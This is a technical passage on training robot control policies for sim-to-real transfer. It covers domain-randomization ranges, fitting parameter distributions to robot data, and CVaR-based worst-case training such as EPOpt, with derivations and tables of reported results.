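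Very wide parameter ranges can include impossible tasks. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a robot arm to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When they widely varied the peg size, hole size and rope properties, many simulated tasks had a peg too large for the hole or a rope too short to reach it.

Unsolvable models do little harm to a mean objective but can make a tail objective useless for training. Suppose that every policy gets a return of 0 on a tenth of the models and a higher return on the rest. The unsolvable models contribute the same amount to every policy's mean, so the ranking of policies depends only on the solvable models. At ε = 0.1, however, the tail consists entirely of unsolvable models, so CVaR is 0 for every policy and training on the tail gives no information about how to improve. Engineers therefore need to know that the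 worst cases in the ensemble are solvable before they lower ε.

### Parameters that belong together

Most source distributions draw each parameter independently, which can produce combinations that no robot has. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that strongly inconsistent combinations can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter, and recommends building known dependencies into the ranges.

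The static friction coefficient, which applies before a foot starts to slide, should be at least as large as the dynamic coefficient, which applies while it slides. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* describes the standard procedure in the simulation toolkit Isaac Lab, which samples the two separately and then lowers the dynamic coefficient to match the static one wherever it is larger. This removes impossible combinations but distorts the distribution. If both coefficients have the same uniform range, they end up exactly equal in half of all draws.

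Correlation between parameters can change CVaR far more than the mean. Suppose a heavy load and weak motors each occur in 10 per cent of models, and the robot's return is 0 when both occur and 100 otherwise. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide in 1 per cent of models, so the mean is 99 and CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 90. If a heavy load always comes with weak motors, perhaps because the battery's voltage drops under load, they coincide in 10 per cent of models, which lowers the mean to 90 and CVaR to 0.

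Sampling parameters independently can also make the ensemble too pessimistic, especially after measurement. The force needed to slide a box at a steady speed is proportional to its mass times the friction coefficient. A single force reading could therefore fit a heavy box on a slippery table or a light box on a rough one, but not a heavy box on a rough table. If engineers convert the reading into separate ranges for mass and friction, the ensemble will again include the heavy box on the rough table. That combination is the hardest to push, so it is likely to be in the tail.

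### Learning the ranges in simulation

Several methods adjust the source distribution during training without robot data. They use the policy's performance to separate useful settings from hopeless ones.

Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, start from a deliberately wide prior p and learn a training distribution q by maximizing

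E[ J(ξ) log q(ξ) ] − λ KL(p ‖ q), with ξ drawn from p

Here J(ξ) is the current policy's return, rescaled to a standard range. The first term raises q where the return is high. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and keeps q from concentrating on a few easy cases. Because p is fixed, the two terms combine into E[ (J(ξ) + λ) log q(ξ) ]. If J(ξ) + λ is positive everywhere and q can take any shape, the best q is proportional to p(ξ) × (J(ξ) + λ). The method therefore gives more weight to settings with high returns, which is the reverse of what CVaR does in its dual form.

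For the simulated hopper, the initial range of torso sizes was −0.1 to 0.2, which includes impossible negative values. The learned range was about 0.0015 to 0.09, closely matching the sizes at which ordinary training from scratch succeeds, and seven repetitions gave nearly the same limits. However, returns don't always rule out physically meaningless values. The learned friction range for the same hopper still ran from −3 to 3, although a negative friction coefficient has no ordinary physical meaning.

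Mozifian and colleagues also combined their method with EPOpt's rule, running 100 rollouts per iteration and updating the policy on the worst ten. The learned range of torso sizes then widened to roughly 0 to 0.14. On sizes from 0.01 to 0.09, the policy passed a return of 3,000 in about half the iterations that EPOpt needed with a fixed wide range. The researchers take the wider learned range as a sign that training on the worst cases offsets the drift towards easy settings. That is plausible, but they did not evaluate the policy on sizes above 0.09, so it is unclear how well it handled them. The whole study was in simulation, and the policies received the simulator parameters as an input, unlike EPOpt's.

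A *self-paced curriculum* starts with easy settings and moves towards a target distribution only as fast as the policy's performance allows. Engineers still have to specify the target. Xu and Tran used a simpler schedule, widening the ranges from 0 to 5 per cent over the first 100 episodes regardless of performance. An automatic method from 2019 needs no target and widens each uniform range whenever the policy does well at that range's boundary.

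DORAEMON, the method of Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, also needs no target. It looks for the broadest distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

maximize H(q), subject to P(success) ≥ α

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For a uniform distribution of width b − a, it equals log(b − a). The engineers define success, for example as a box ending within 3 centimetres of its goal, and set the required success rate α. After a batch of rollouts, the software estimates the success rate under nearby distributions by weighting each existing rollout by the ratio of new to old probability density. It then moves to the broadest nearby distribution with an estimated success rate of at least α. If the current success rate has dropped below α, it first moves to a nearby distribution with a higher success rate. The policy receives recent observations and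 actions, from which it can infer something about the parameters.

They tested the method on a real arm with the off-centre box, using 30 pushes for each kind of training:

| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Successes on the robot, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 15% | 4 |
| Fixed wide uniform ranges | 0.02% | 0 |
| Ranges widened at their boundaries | 30% | 8 |
| Method of Mozifian and colleagues | 38% | 14 |
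| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 |

All ten policies trained with fixed wide ranges failed to learn any useful behaviour, a worse result than training with no randomization. The two best methods differ by four pushes, which is too few to rank them confidently on hardware.

DORAEMON's output distribution would need adjusting before use with a tail objective. The experiments used α = 0.5, so up to half the rollouts may fail, some of them because the task is impossible. In a demonstration with a cart on a slope, the final distribution included angles at which gravity exceeds the cart's maximum force. If half the rollouts fail, the worst tenth (ε = 0.1) are all failures. That tail would include a successful rollout only if the success rate exceeded 90 per cent.

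### Fitting the distribution to robot data

Learning the ranges in simulation can remove hopeless settings, but engineers need measurements from the robot to tell which of the remaining settings resemble it. Methods that use these measurements differ in how much robot time they need and what kind of distribution over the parameters they return.

**EPOpt's reweighting.** After each episode on the target, the software samples many parameter settings and gives each a weight by Bayes' rule:

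weight(ξ) ∝ L(τ | ξ) × p(ξ) / s(ξ)

L(τ | ξ) is the probability density of the observed trajectory τ in the simulator with parameters ξ, p is the current source distribution, and s is the distribution the samples came from. The software fits a new normal distribution to the weighted samples, trains a policy on the worst cases from that distribution, runs the policy for one more episode, and repeats.

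Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this on a hopper whose torso mass and friction were far from the dense part of the initial distribution. After 5 trajectories the return exceeded 2,500, which roughly means the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. After 11 episodes they had a good policy. Training from scratch on the target alone would have taken more than 20,000 trajectories. The target was itself a simulation with the same equations, so some parameter setting could reproduce it exactly.

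The update is harder to trust when the data come from a real robot. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the transitions in a trajectory, so small differences accumulate. If each of 1,000 steps is 1 per cent more likely under one friction value than another, the whole trajectory is about 21,000 times more likely. When the simulator lacks some effect, such as gear friction, the update can therefore put nearly all the probability on a wrong value that happens to compensate for it. The update also cannot restore a setting that has zero probability under p, and Rajeswaran and colleagues note that adaptation becomes unreliable when the truth has very low probability in the prior. The number of samples needed grows with the number of parameters.

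**SimOpt**, by Chebotar and colleagues, brought the loop to real robots. They train a policy on the current distribution, then run it a few times on the robot and in simulators with many sampled settings. They then shift the distribution towards settings whose simulated observations resemble the real ones. They keep each shift small by capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the comparison uses a policy trained on the old distribution. They fit a normal distribution with a covariance matrix that can represent correlated parameters. The method transferred policies to an ABB Yumi arm for the peg task and to a Franka Panda arm for opening a drawer. Chebotar and colleagues contrast SimOpt, which maximizes the average return, with EPOpt, which maximizes the return in the worst cases. The drawback of SimOpt is that the robot has to run policies from intermediate stages of training.

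*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) estimates a full posterior distribution, meaning the probability of each parameter setting given the robot's data. The method runs a simulator with many settings, trains a model to predict the parameters from the resulting trajectories, and applies that model to trajectories from the robot. In the paper's tests, randomizing over this posterior gave better results than randomizing over uniform priors. A posterior is the natural input for a tail objective because its width represents the engineers' remaining uncertainty about the parameters. The weakness is that the model is trained only on simulated trajectories, which real ones may not resemble.

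*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) fits the parameter distributions to a fixed set of recorded data, so the robot never has to run an unfinished policy. For each recorded transition, the software puts the simulator in the recorded state, applies the recorded action under many sampled parameter settings, and fits a normal distribution to the resulting next states. It then adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, treating the parameters as uncorrelated, to make the real next states as probable as possible. Engineers also set an allowance for sensor noise. If the allowance is too small, the fit counts noise as variation in the physics and the ranges become too wide, and if it is too large, the ranges shrink to a point.

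DROPO was designed partly in response to DROID, an earlier method that minimizes the squared difference between simulated and real trajectories. If one parameter setting has the smallest squared error, spreading probability to any other setting can only raise the average error, so the best distribution is a single point. DROPO instead maximizes a likelihood, which allows a wider distribution when no single setting explains all the data.

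This worked in a simulated test. The data came from a hopper, and the simulator's torso was set 1 kilogram too light, an error the software was not allowed to correct. DROPO widened the distributions of the other three masses, with standard deviations of 0.67, 0.21 and 0.83 kilograms, and the resulting policies performed almost as well as one trained on the true hopper. DROID chose a single value for each of those masses, one of them about 32 per cent too high, and its policies did much worse.

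The hardware tests are harder to interpret. When a robot arm hit a hockey puck towards a target, DROPO and DROID performed about equally, and both beat uniform ranges. When an arm pushed an unevenly loaded box, DROPO was consistently best, bringing the box as close as 2 centimetres to its goal. However, the distribution it had fitted was extremely narrow. From a single recording of about 13 seconds, it estimated the box's mass as 1.065 kilograms with a standard deviation of 0.13 grams, while DROID estimated 0.826 kilograms from the same recording. DROPO's advantage on the real box therefore probably came from better central values, and the evidence that its widths help comes from simulation. BayesSim did worse on this box, and one version placed the centre of mass more than 20 centimetres from the middle in each direction, well outside the box. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki had to adapt BayesSim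 to human demonstrations, since it normally assumes access to the policy that collected the data.

**What theory guarantees.** Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse fits of DROPO's kind. They prove that as the number of recorded transitions grows, the mean of the fitted normal distribution converges to the true parameters and its covariance converges to zero. The proof needs several assumptions:

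- One setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly.
- The transitions are independent draws from the real system. A weaker condition, that their statistics stay stable over time, is enough for the basic result.
- The parameters lie in a bounded region, and the simulator's transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with them.
- Every candidate distribution gives each recorded transition a probability density above some fixed minimum, which they later relax.
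- The data identify the parameters, meaning that no other distribution would produce the same transitions in the recorded situations.

The last assumption often fails for robots. For example, a recording in which an object never moves contains no information about its friction. The fit then converges only to the set of distributions that are indistinguishable given the data, and Fickinger and colleagues cannot bound the size of that set in general. If no simulator matches the robot, the fit still converges to whatever distribution makes the data most probable, but a policy trained on that distribution is not guaranteed to work.

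### Measuring or randomizing

Measuring the robot can replace some of the randomization. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches using a simulated pendulum in place of the robot. Its mass and length were 2.0 and 1.5, while the initial guess was 1.0 for both. Without measurements, policies earned returns between −771 and −717 (higher is better), however wide the randomization range around the guess. Five measured rollouts raised the return to about −420, and ten raised it to −344.

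Randomizing both parameters over the full plausible range, from 0.3 to 3.0, scored −749 even though the range contained the true values. Once any measurements were available, training only at the estimated values worked best, and varying the parameters by up to 50 per cent around them lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. A wider range helped significantly only when there were no measurements and the initial guess was even further from the true values.

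This experiment favours measurement about as strongly as any could, because the simulator had the right equations and only two unknowns. Rizvi and Tomar say that wide ranges may also have needed longer training. They expect wide ranges to be more useful when the equations are wrong. Other researchers have found even random forces competitive in that setting. Rizvi and Tomar trained on the average return, so the experiment did not test whether a tail objective would have made better use of the wide range.

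### What narrowing does to a tail objective

In the friction example, narrowing the distribution can remove the disagreement between the mean and CVaR in favour of either policy. Suppose measurement reduces the range from 0.36–1.0 to 0.5–0.7. The fast policy then returns 100 on every floor and is selected at every ε. If measurement instead gives 0.36–0.46, 40 per cent of the floors are too slippery for the fast policy. Its mean is 60 and its CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 0, so both objectives select the cautious policy.

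If the distribution shrinks to a single model, the model-level CVaR equals the expected return in that model at every tail level ε. EPOpt's algorithm still ranks rollouts, so it remains risk-averse, but only to chance variation within that model.

That is the right outcome if the engineers know the parameters, but a narrow fit does not prove that they do. A posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, so its width measures the remaining uncertainty. The width of a maximum-likelihood fit such as DROPO's measures how much the parameters must vary to explain the recorded data. If a single setting explains one short recording well, that width is near zero. For the box's mass, two methods gave estimates 239 grams apart from the same recording, yet one of them reported a standard deviation of 0.13 grams.

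CVaR cannot make up for a fitted distribution that is too narrow. Suppose the true friction lies three standard deviations below the mean of a fitted normal distribution. Under that distribution, floors at least that slippery have a probability of 0.135 per cent. At ε = 0.1, the adversary in CVaR's dual form can multiply this probability by at most 10, to 1.35 per cent, so the floor the robot will actually walk on has almost no influence on training. Engineers who want the tail to reflect their uncertainty therefore have to widen the distribution itself, for example by repeating the fit on separate recordings and making the range at least as wide as the spread of the results.

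## Training on the worst rollouts: EPOpt step by step

Once engineers have chosen a source distribution, EPOpt trains the policy on it with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm. The algorithm simulates a batch of rollouts with the current policy, estimates which small change to the network's weights would raise the return, and makes that change. But EPOpt discards most of the batch before estimating the change, which alters the gradient calculation, makes training less stable, and wastes more rollouts.

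### One iteration

In the hopper experiments of Rajeswaran and colleagues, the policy is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It outputs a mean torque for each of the three joints, and the software adds random noise to each torque. In each iteration, EPOpt runs the current policy once in each of the 240 sampled simulators and finds the ε-quantile of the returns, which at ε = 0.1 is the 24th lowest. It then makes one policy-gradient update using only the 24 rollouts at or below that quantile.

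EPOpt updates the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy's action probabilities. Other batch policy-gradient methods could replace it, but in a comparison at ε = 1, TRPO learned much better than REINFORCE, a simpler classic method.

### The CVaR policy gradient

It helps to start with the gradient of the mean return. Let τ be a rollout, R its return, and P(τ; θ) its probability when the policy network has weights θ. Then

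∇E[ R ] = E[ R ∇log P(τ; θ) ]

Moving the weights θ a small step in the direction of the vector ∇log P(τ; θ) makes rollout τ more likely. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the simulator parameters, the starting state, each action and each resulting transition. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so ∇log P(τ; θ) is the sum of ∇log π(a | s; θ) over the time steps, where π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The software can therefore compute ∇log P(τ; θ) without a formula for the simulator's transition probabilities.

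Subtracting a constant b, called a *baseline*, from every return leaves this gradient unchanged on average, because total probability is always 1 and so the vectors ∇log P(τ; θ) average to zero. A good baseline reduces the noise in the estimate.

In the tail, the choice of baseline affects the answer. Let f(z; θ) be the probability density of the return, and q its ε-quantile. Two equations, with both integrals running up to q, describe the tail:

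∫ f(z; θ) dz = ε

CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ z f(z; θ) dz

A change in θ alters the density f and also moves the edge q. Differentiating the first equation, whose right-hand side is constant, gives

∫ ∇f dz + f(q) ∇q = 0

Differentiating the second gives

∇CVaR = (1/ε) [ ∫ z ∇f dz + q f(q) ∇q ]

From the first result, f(q) ∇q equals −∫ ∇f dz. Substituting this, and writing ∇f as f ∇log f, gives

∇CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ (z − q) ∇f dz = E[ (R − q) ∇log f(R; θ) | R ≤ q ]

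Tamar and colleagues prove that the same formula holds with ∇log P(τ; θ) in place of ∇log f if the return is bounded and varies continuously. To estimate the gradient from N rollouts, the software sums (R − q) ∇log P(τ; θ) over the tail and divides by εN.

The tail always holds a fraction ε of the probability, so if an update makes a bad rollout with return R less likely, a rollout with return q from just above the tail's edge takes its place. The improvement is therefore q − R, which explains the subtraction of q.

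In the earlier friction table, the fast gait's two lowest returns were 10 and 30. If each came from a single rollout and ε were 0.2, q would be 30 and the weights would be 10 − 30 = −20 and 30 − 30 = 0, so the update would make the worst rollout less likely. Without subtracting q, the weights would be +10 and +30, and the update would make both rollouts more likely.

Tamar and colleagues show how large this error can become. Suppose the return is normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.5. Raising θ by one unit raises CVaR by one unit, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the expected estimate is about 1 − 0.8θ, which is −7 at θ = 10 and would lower the return. (The paper prints the sign of θ the other way round.)

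The software estimates q from the same batch, which biases the gradient slightly. Tamar and colleagues show that this bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They also prove that training converges to a local optimum if the number of rollouts per iteration keeps growing, even very slowly. EPOpt keeps it at 240, so the proof does not cover EPOpt. The best policy for CVaR may also depend on how much reward it has already collected in the episode, which EPOpt's policy does not receive as an input. The Tetris controller that Tamar and colleagues trained did not receive it either and still learned sensible play.

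The same gradient can also enforce a minimum CVaR while training maximizes the mean, a variant that researchers have since tried on a quadruped.

### How EPOpt departs from this gradient

As its baseline, EPOpt subtracts an estimate of the remaining return instead of the quantile. The estimate is a linear function of time-varying features, and the software fits it only to the tail rollouts. The update therefore compares each tail rollout with a typical tail rollout.

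If the baseline is the quantile, every weight is zero or negative, so the update can only make rollouts less likely. EPOpt's baseline gives roughly half of the tail rollouts positive weights, so the update makes a poor rollout more likely if it was better than most of the other poor ones.

Rajeswaran and colleagues cite a result from Tamar and colleagues to justify using a baseline, but that result concerns one particular baseline, the quantile. In the example with the normal distribution, subtracting the tail average instead gives an expected estimate of 0.36, which has the right direction but is about a third of the true value of 1. In a network with thousands of weights, the missing part could also change the estimate's direction.

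There is a case in which EPOpt's baseline does little harm. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) gives the gradient for a tail taken over models instead of rollouts. In terms of returns, it is

∇CVaR = E[ ∇J(θ, ξ) | J(θ, ξ) ≤ q ]

This is the average of the ordinary gradients in the worst models. It needs no quantile term, because the policy doesn't affect which parameters the software draws. Each J(θ, ξ) is an ordinary mean, so subtracting a baseline within a model causes no bias. EPOpt's update approximates this gradient when a rollout's return depends almost entirely on its simulator parameters, because the 24 lowest returns then come from the worst models. The approximation fails when low returns are largely due to chance.

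### The warm-up and the baseline in practice

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training at a small ε from the start was unstable, so they ran the first 100 iterations at ε = 1, using all 240 rollouts, and then switched to the small ε for another 100. An untrained hopper falls in nearly every simulator. The few rollouts in which it happens to stay up longer contain the useful information about how to hop, but a small ε discards them because they have the highest returns. Starting at ε = 1 lets the policy learn from them first.

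They also tested training without a baseline. At ε = 1, the policy learned much less than with one. To test ε = 0.1, they first trained for 100 iterations at ε = 1 with a baseline, then switched to ε = 0.1 without one, and the average return fell very quickly. It also fell when the first 100 iterations had no baseline.

The gradient formula may explain why the fall was so fast. The hopper's reward at each step is its forward speed plus a bonus of 1 for staying up, minus a small penalty for effort, so nearly all returns are positive. Without a baseline, all 24 tail rollouts have positive weights, and every update makes the worst behaviour more likely. At ε = 1 a missing baseline only adds noise, which a larger batch would reduce, but at ε = 0.1 it also adds a systematic error that no batch size would remove.

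### Wasted rollouts and ignored successes

Even with a warm-up and a baseline, tail gradients are noisy and require many simulated rollouts. An average over 24 rollouts has a standard error about 3.2 times as large as an average over 240, if the rollouts in both sets vary equally. To base each update on 240 tail rollouts, the software would have to simulate 2,400. In the second half of the hopper run, it simulated 24,000 rollouts and trained on 2,400 of them.

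Training only on the tail also excludes successful behaviour from the update, which Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They demonstrate it in a simulated maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each time step deducts one, up to a limit of 32. In 20 per cent of episodes, a guard on the short path deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The long path has the higher CVaR at ε = 0.05, although its average return is lower.

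An agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient took the long path in up to half of the episodes in some batches, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5 per cent, so the agent never learned from them. In most updates, the agent had wandered through all of the worst episodes without reaching the guard or the target, and each episode returned exactly −32. The quantile q was then also −32, so every weight R − q was zero and the policy did not change.

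The agent is very unlikely to escape this situation by luck. Suppose a fraction β > ε of rollouts ties for the lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n updates, with N rollouts each, is at most n × exp(−2N(β − ε)²). With ε = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 rollouts per update, this bound is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because the estimated quantile is then more likely to equal the tied return.

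Exact ties are unlikely for a walking robot whose reward includes its speed, but they are common in tasks that give a reward only for success, such as inserting a peg, because all failures have the same return.

### Over-sampling the hard cases

The software can get more from each batch by drawing hard parameter settings more often than the source distribution p would. To keep the objective the same, it multiplies each rollout's contribution by p(ξ)/s(ξ), where s is the distribution it drew from. If it draws slippery floors five times as often, each slippery rollout counts a fifth as much. Tamar and colleagues used a correction of this kind, called importance sampling, in Tetris at ε = 0.01. With 200 games per update, the tail held only two, and over-sampling bad games made training converge more than twice as fast.

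The hard settings are not known in advance, and they change as the policy learns. CeSoR, the method of Greenberg and colleagues, estimates them during training. After each batch, it shifts the sampling distribution towards the settings in which episodes went worst. A fifth of every batch still comes from the original distribution, in case other settings become hard later. The tail level starts at 1 and falls steadily, reaching the target ε after 80 per cent of training.

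In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when training combined over-sampling with a falling tail level. With a falling tail level alone, it learned from episodes on the long path but still came to prefer the short one, because the higher tail levels during training made it less risk-averse. Over-sampling alone left it as blind to success as before.

Greenberg and colleagues report that starting from a policy trained on the mean encouraged the short path. EPOpt's warm-up at ε = 1 also trains on the mean. It is therefore useful if a cautious policy is a modified version of the policy with the best average, as may be true for the hopper, but it can do harm if caution requires a different strategy.

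Another test of CeSoR used a driving game, with ε = 0.01. The agent follows an erratic car that makes 20 random decisions per episode, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of an emergency stop, so about 4 per cent of episodes contain one. CeSoR reduced the average penalty in the worst 1 per cent of episodes by 28 per cent and avoided the rare collisions that occurred after training on the mean. The standard CVaR gradient is designed to improve those worst episodes, but it did worse on them than training on the mean.

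In theory, drawing rollouts exactly from the tail would reduce gradient variance by a factor of at least 1/ε, or tenfold at ε = 0.1. The real gain is smaller because the sampling distribution only approximates the tail. CeSoR also requires control over the conditions of each episode, which a simulator ensemble provides. *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, the 2023 successor, also supports over-sampling hard cases, which worked in the continuous-control tasks where discarding easy ones prevented learning.

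### Capping returns instead of discarding rollouts

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every rollout but replace any return above a cap C with C itself. Training then maximizes the mean of the capped returns:

maximize E[ min(R, C) ]

This problem has the same solution as maximizing CVaR if C is the ε-quantile of returns under the best policy for CVaR. The proof splits a policy's returns at its own ε-quantile. The lowest fraction ε contributes at most ε times the highest achievable CVaR. The rest contribute at most (1 − ε) × C, because each return is capped at C. The best policy for CVaR reaches both limits, and any other policy that does must have the same CVaR.

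For example, of the two gaits in the friction table, the cautious one has the higher CVaR at ε = 0.2, and its quantile is 64. If we cap returns at 64, the fast gait's ten returns become 10, 30 and eight values of 64, with a mean of 55.2. The cautious gait's become 60 and nine values of 64, with a mean of 63.6. Like CVaR, the capped mean is higher for the cautious gait, but it uses all ten returns. Successful rollouts now help the policy learn too, although any return above 64 counts only as 64.

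The right cap is unknown until training has found the best policy, so after each update the software moves C part of the way towards the current policy's quantile. It also keeps C above a fixed floor, because a cap below every return would give all rollouts the same capped return.

Mead and colleagues compared capping with a method that applies PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to only the worst fraction of rollouts. It also fits its baseline only to those rollouts, so it closely resembles EPOpt. In a harder version of the guarded maze at ε = 0.05, they ran each method six times:

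| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Did not learn to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst 5% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a route-planning task with random travel times, PPO on the tail performed about as well as capping in six of its eight runs, but in the other two it never learned to reach the goal. The paper's main comparison leaves out those two runs.

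The weak point of capping is its floor. In the mazes, a high floor led the agent to the short path. In Lunar Lander, the test with the most realistic physics, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad and gets an added random bonus for landing on the right-hand side. A floor just above the return of a do-nothing policy did not work consistently there. Capping succeeded when the floor was the CVaR of a policy trained on the mean return, but training that policy took 400,000 extra time steps. None of the tests varied masses or friction, so capping remains untested on the kind of ensemble that EPOpt uses.

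### Predicting which environments will be hard

At ε = 0.1, EPOpt simulates 240 rollouts to find the 24 worst. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of that simulation with prediction. Its method, MPTS, records the parameters and return of every environment used in training and fits a small neural network to predict the return from the parameters. Before each update, MPTS draws a large pool of candidate parameter settings, scores each by how bad and how uncertain its predicted return is, and simulates only those with the highest scores. With EPOpt's numbers, it could draw 240 candidates and simulate 24.

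The predictions were rough but still accurate enough to improve on random sampling. In Ergo-Reacher, a simulated robot arm, their correlation with the actual results stayed near 0.4. In Lunar Lander with a randomized engine strength, it peaked above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3.

Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, identify a reason for the errors. The network learns from returns the policy earned before its latest update, but the software uses the predictions to choose environments for the updated policy. An update can change which of two environments is harder. Their analysis shows that part of the prediction error is proportional to the learning rate and would remain even with more data. In their version, the network learns to predict the next batch's returns from the latest batch. It also trains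 on the three most recent batches, giving older ones less weight.

They compared six training methods, with ten runs each. For four of them, the table gives the average return on the worst 10 per cent of test environments:

| Choice of training environments | Lunar Lander | Ergo-Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the source distribution | 185.5 | 70.1 |
| Worst half of a double-sized batch | 96.8 | 72.9 |
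| MPTS | 251.8 | 75.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | 265.8 | 78.3 |

In Lunar Lander, training on the worst half of each batch nearly halved the tail return, which it was meant to raise. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure and suggest that it happens when training keeps selecting environments that no policy can solve. In Lunar Lander, these are probably the ones with the weakest engines. MPTS also selected weak engines more often, but because it favours environments with uncertain predictions, it sampled the whole range of engine strengths early in training.

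Prediction also adds little time. On a simulated walking task, MPTS took 7 per cent longer than random sampling and Wen and colleagues' version took 8 per cent longer, while simulating a double-sized batch and discarding half took 34 per cent longer.

In a curve-fitting test by Wang and colleagues, a candidate pool eight times the size of the training batch gave worse results than a smaller pool, because the selected cases clustered in a few hard regions. To address this, *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards variety among the selected environments, which allows pools 64 times the size of the batch. But selecting one candidate in 64 moves the objective close to the worst case, so engineers who want CVaR at ε = 0.1 would need a smaller pool.

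Because the network predicts a return from the parameters alone, it ranks models and largely averages out the randomness of single rollouts. This follows EPOpt's written objective more closely than EPOpt's own algorithm does, without requiring several rollouts per model. But the domain-randomization experiments took place entirely in simulation and used TD3, a learning algorithm that works differently from TRPO.

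## Setting the tail level, and the alternatives to CVaR

Engineers must choose the tail level, ε, before training on the worst cases. The most direct evidence on how to choose it is one set of results for the simulated hopper. Other researchers have replaced CVaR with the single worst case, an adversary that pushes the robot, or smoother ways of favouring bad models, and several report that EPOpt does worse than their own method.

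### The hopper at eight tail levels

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hopper policies at eight values of ε on the same source distribution and tested each policy on a grid of simulator parameters. The last row is for a policy trained on one model with the mean parameter values.

| ε | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
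| 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 | 2939 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 | 3286 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 665 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 | 3362 |
| 0.3 | 3121 | 706 | 1461 | 1635 | 3251 | 3395 |
| 0.4 | 3126 | 869 | 1013 | 1241 | 3114 | 3412 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 | 3430 |
| 0.75 | 3133 | 952 | 1005 | 1516 | 2187 | 3363 |
| 1 | 3224 | 1060 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 | 3461 |
| Single model | 1710 | 1140 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1323 |

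Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean return by 5 per cent, from 3224 to 3063. The standard deviation drops from 1060 to 579, and the 10th percentile more than doubles, from 1354 to 2848. The hopper fell in more than a quarter of the tests at ε = 1 and in fewer than a tenth at ε = 0.1, by the earlier rule of thumb that a return below 2500 means a fall.

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from the ensemble itself. The single-model policy averages 1710, and ordinary averaging over the ensemble raises that to 3224. Training on the tail then lowers the mean slightly but makes the worst results much better.

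A smaller ε does not always help. At ε = 0.05, the mean drops to 2889 and the 10th percentile falls back to 2633. The 5th percentile rises very slightly, from 1618 to 1662. This setting targets the worst 5%, so the objective may be working as intended. However, each update also used 12 rollouts instead of 24, and noisier gradients could explain the lower returns.

The results at ε = 0.5 are harder to explain. The 5th percentile is 984, below the 1198 of ordinary averaging (ε = 1). Training on the worst half could sacrifice the worst twentieth to improve the rest of that half, but the rest did not improve. If we join the listed percentiles with straight lines, the average return between the 5th percentile and the median is about 2,150 at ε = 0.5 and about 2,190 at ε = 1. Chance differences between training runs are a plausible cause, but Rajeswaran and colleagues do not report results for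 different random seeds.

The table also covers only one simulated robot. A grid weights every parameter combination equally, but extreme values are rare in the source distribution, so a percentile on the grid may not match the same percentile in training. The doubling of the 10th percentile is large enough to take seriously, but the order of neighbouring rows is not reliable.

### Choosing ε for a robot

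Engineers can estimate the cost of a failure more easily than they can justify a tail level, and the hopper results show how to use that estimate to choose the level. Suppose each fall carries a penalty of C units of return, perhaps for repairs, on top of the reward the robot loses by falling. Interpolating between the percentiles gives a fall rate of about 34 per cent at ε = 1 and 9 per cent at ε = 0.1. Training at ε = 0.1 therefore lowers mean return by 161 units and avoids about 0.26 falls per episode. This is worthwhile if C is above roughly 600, about a fifth of the return from a good episode. At ε = 0.05 the robot falls about as often as at 0.1 and earns less, so on these figures 0.05 is not the best choice at any value of C.

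The batch size limits how small ε can be. A batch of N rollouts leaves εN in the tail, so keeping EPOpt's 24 tail rollouts requires a batch of 480 at ε = 0.05 and 2,400 at ε = 0.01. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, also used the worst tenth when they tested EPOpt, which was ten of the 100 rollouts in each batch. They chose that level because it gave the best or nearly the best results on all their training tasks.

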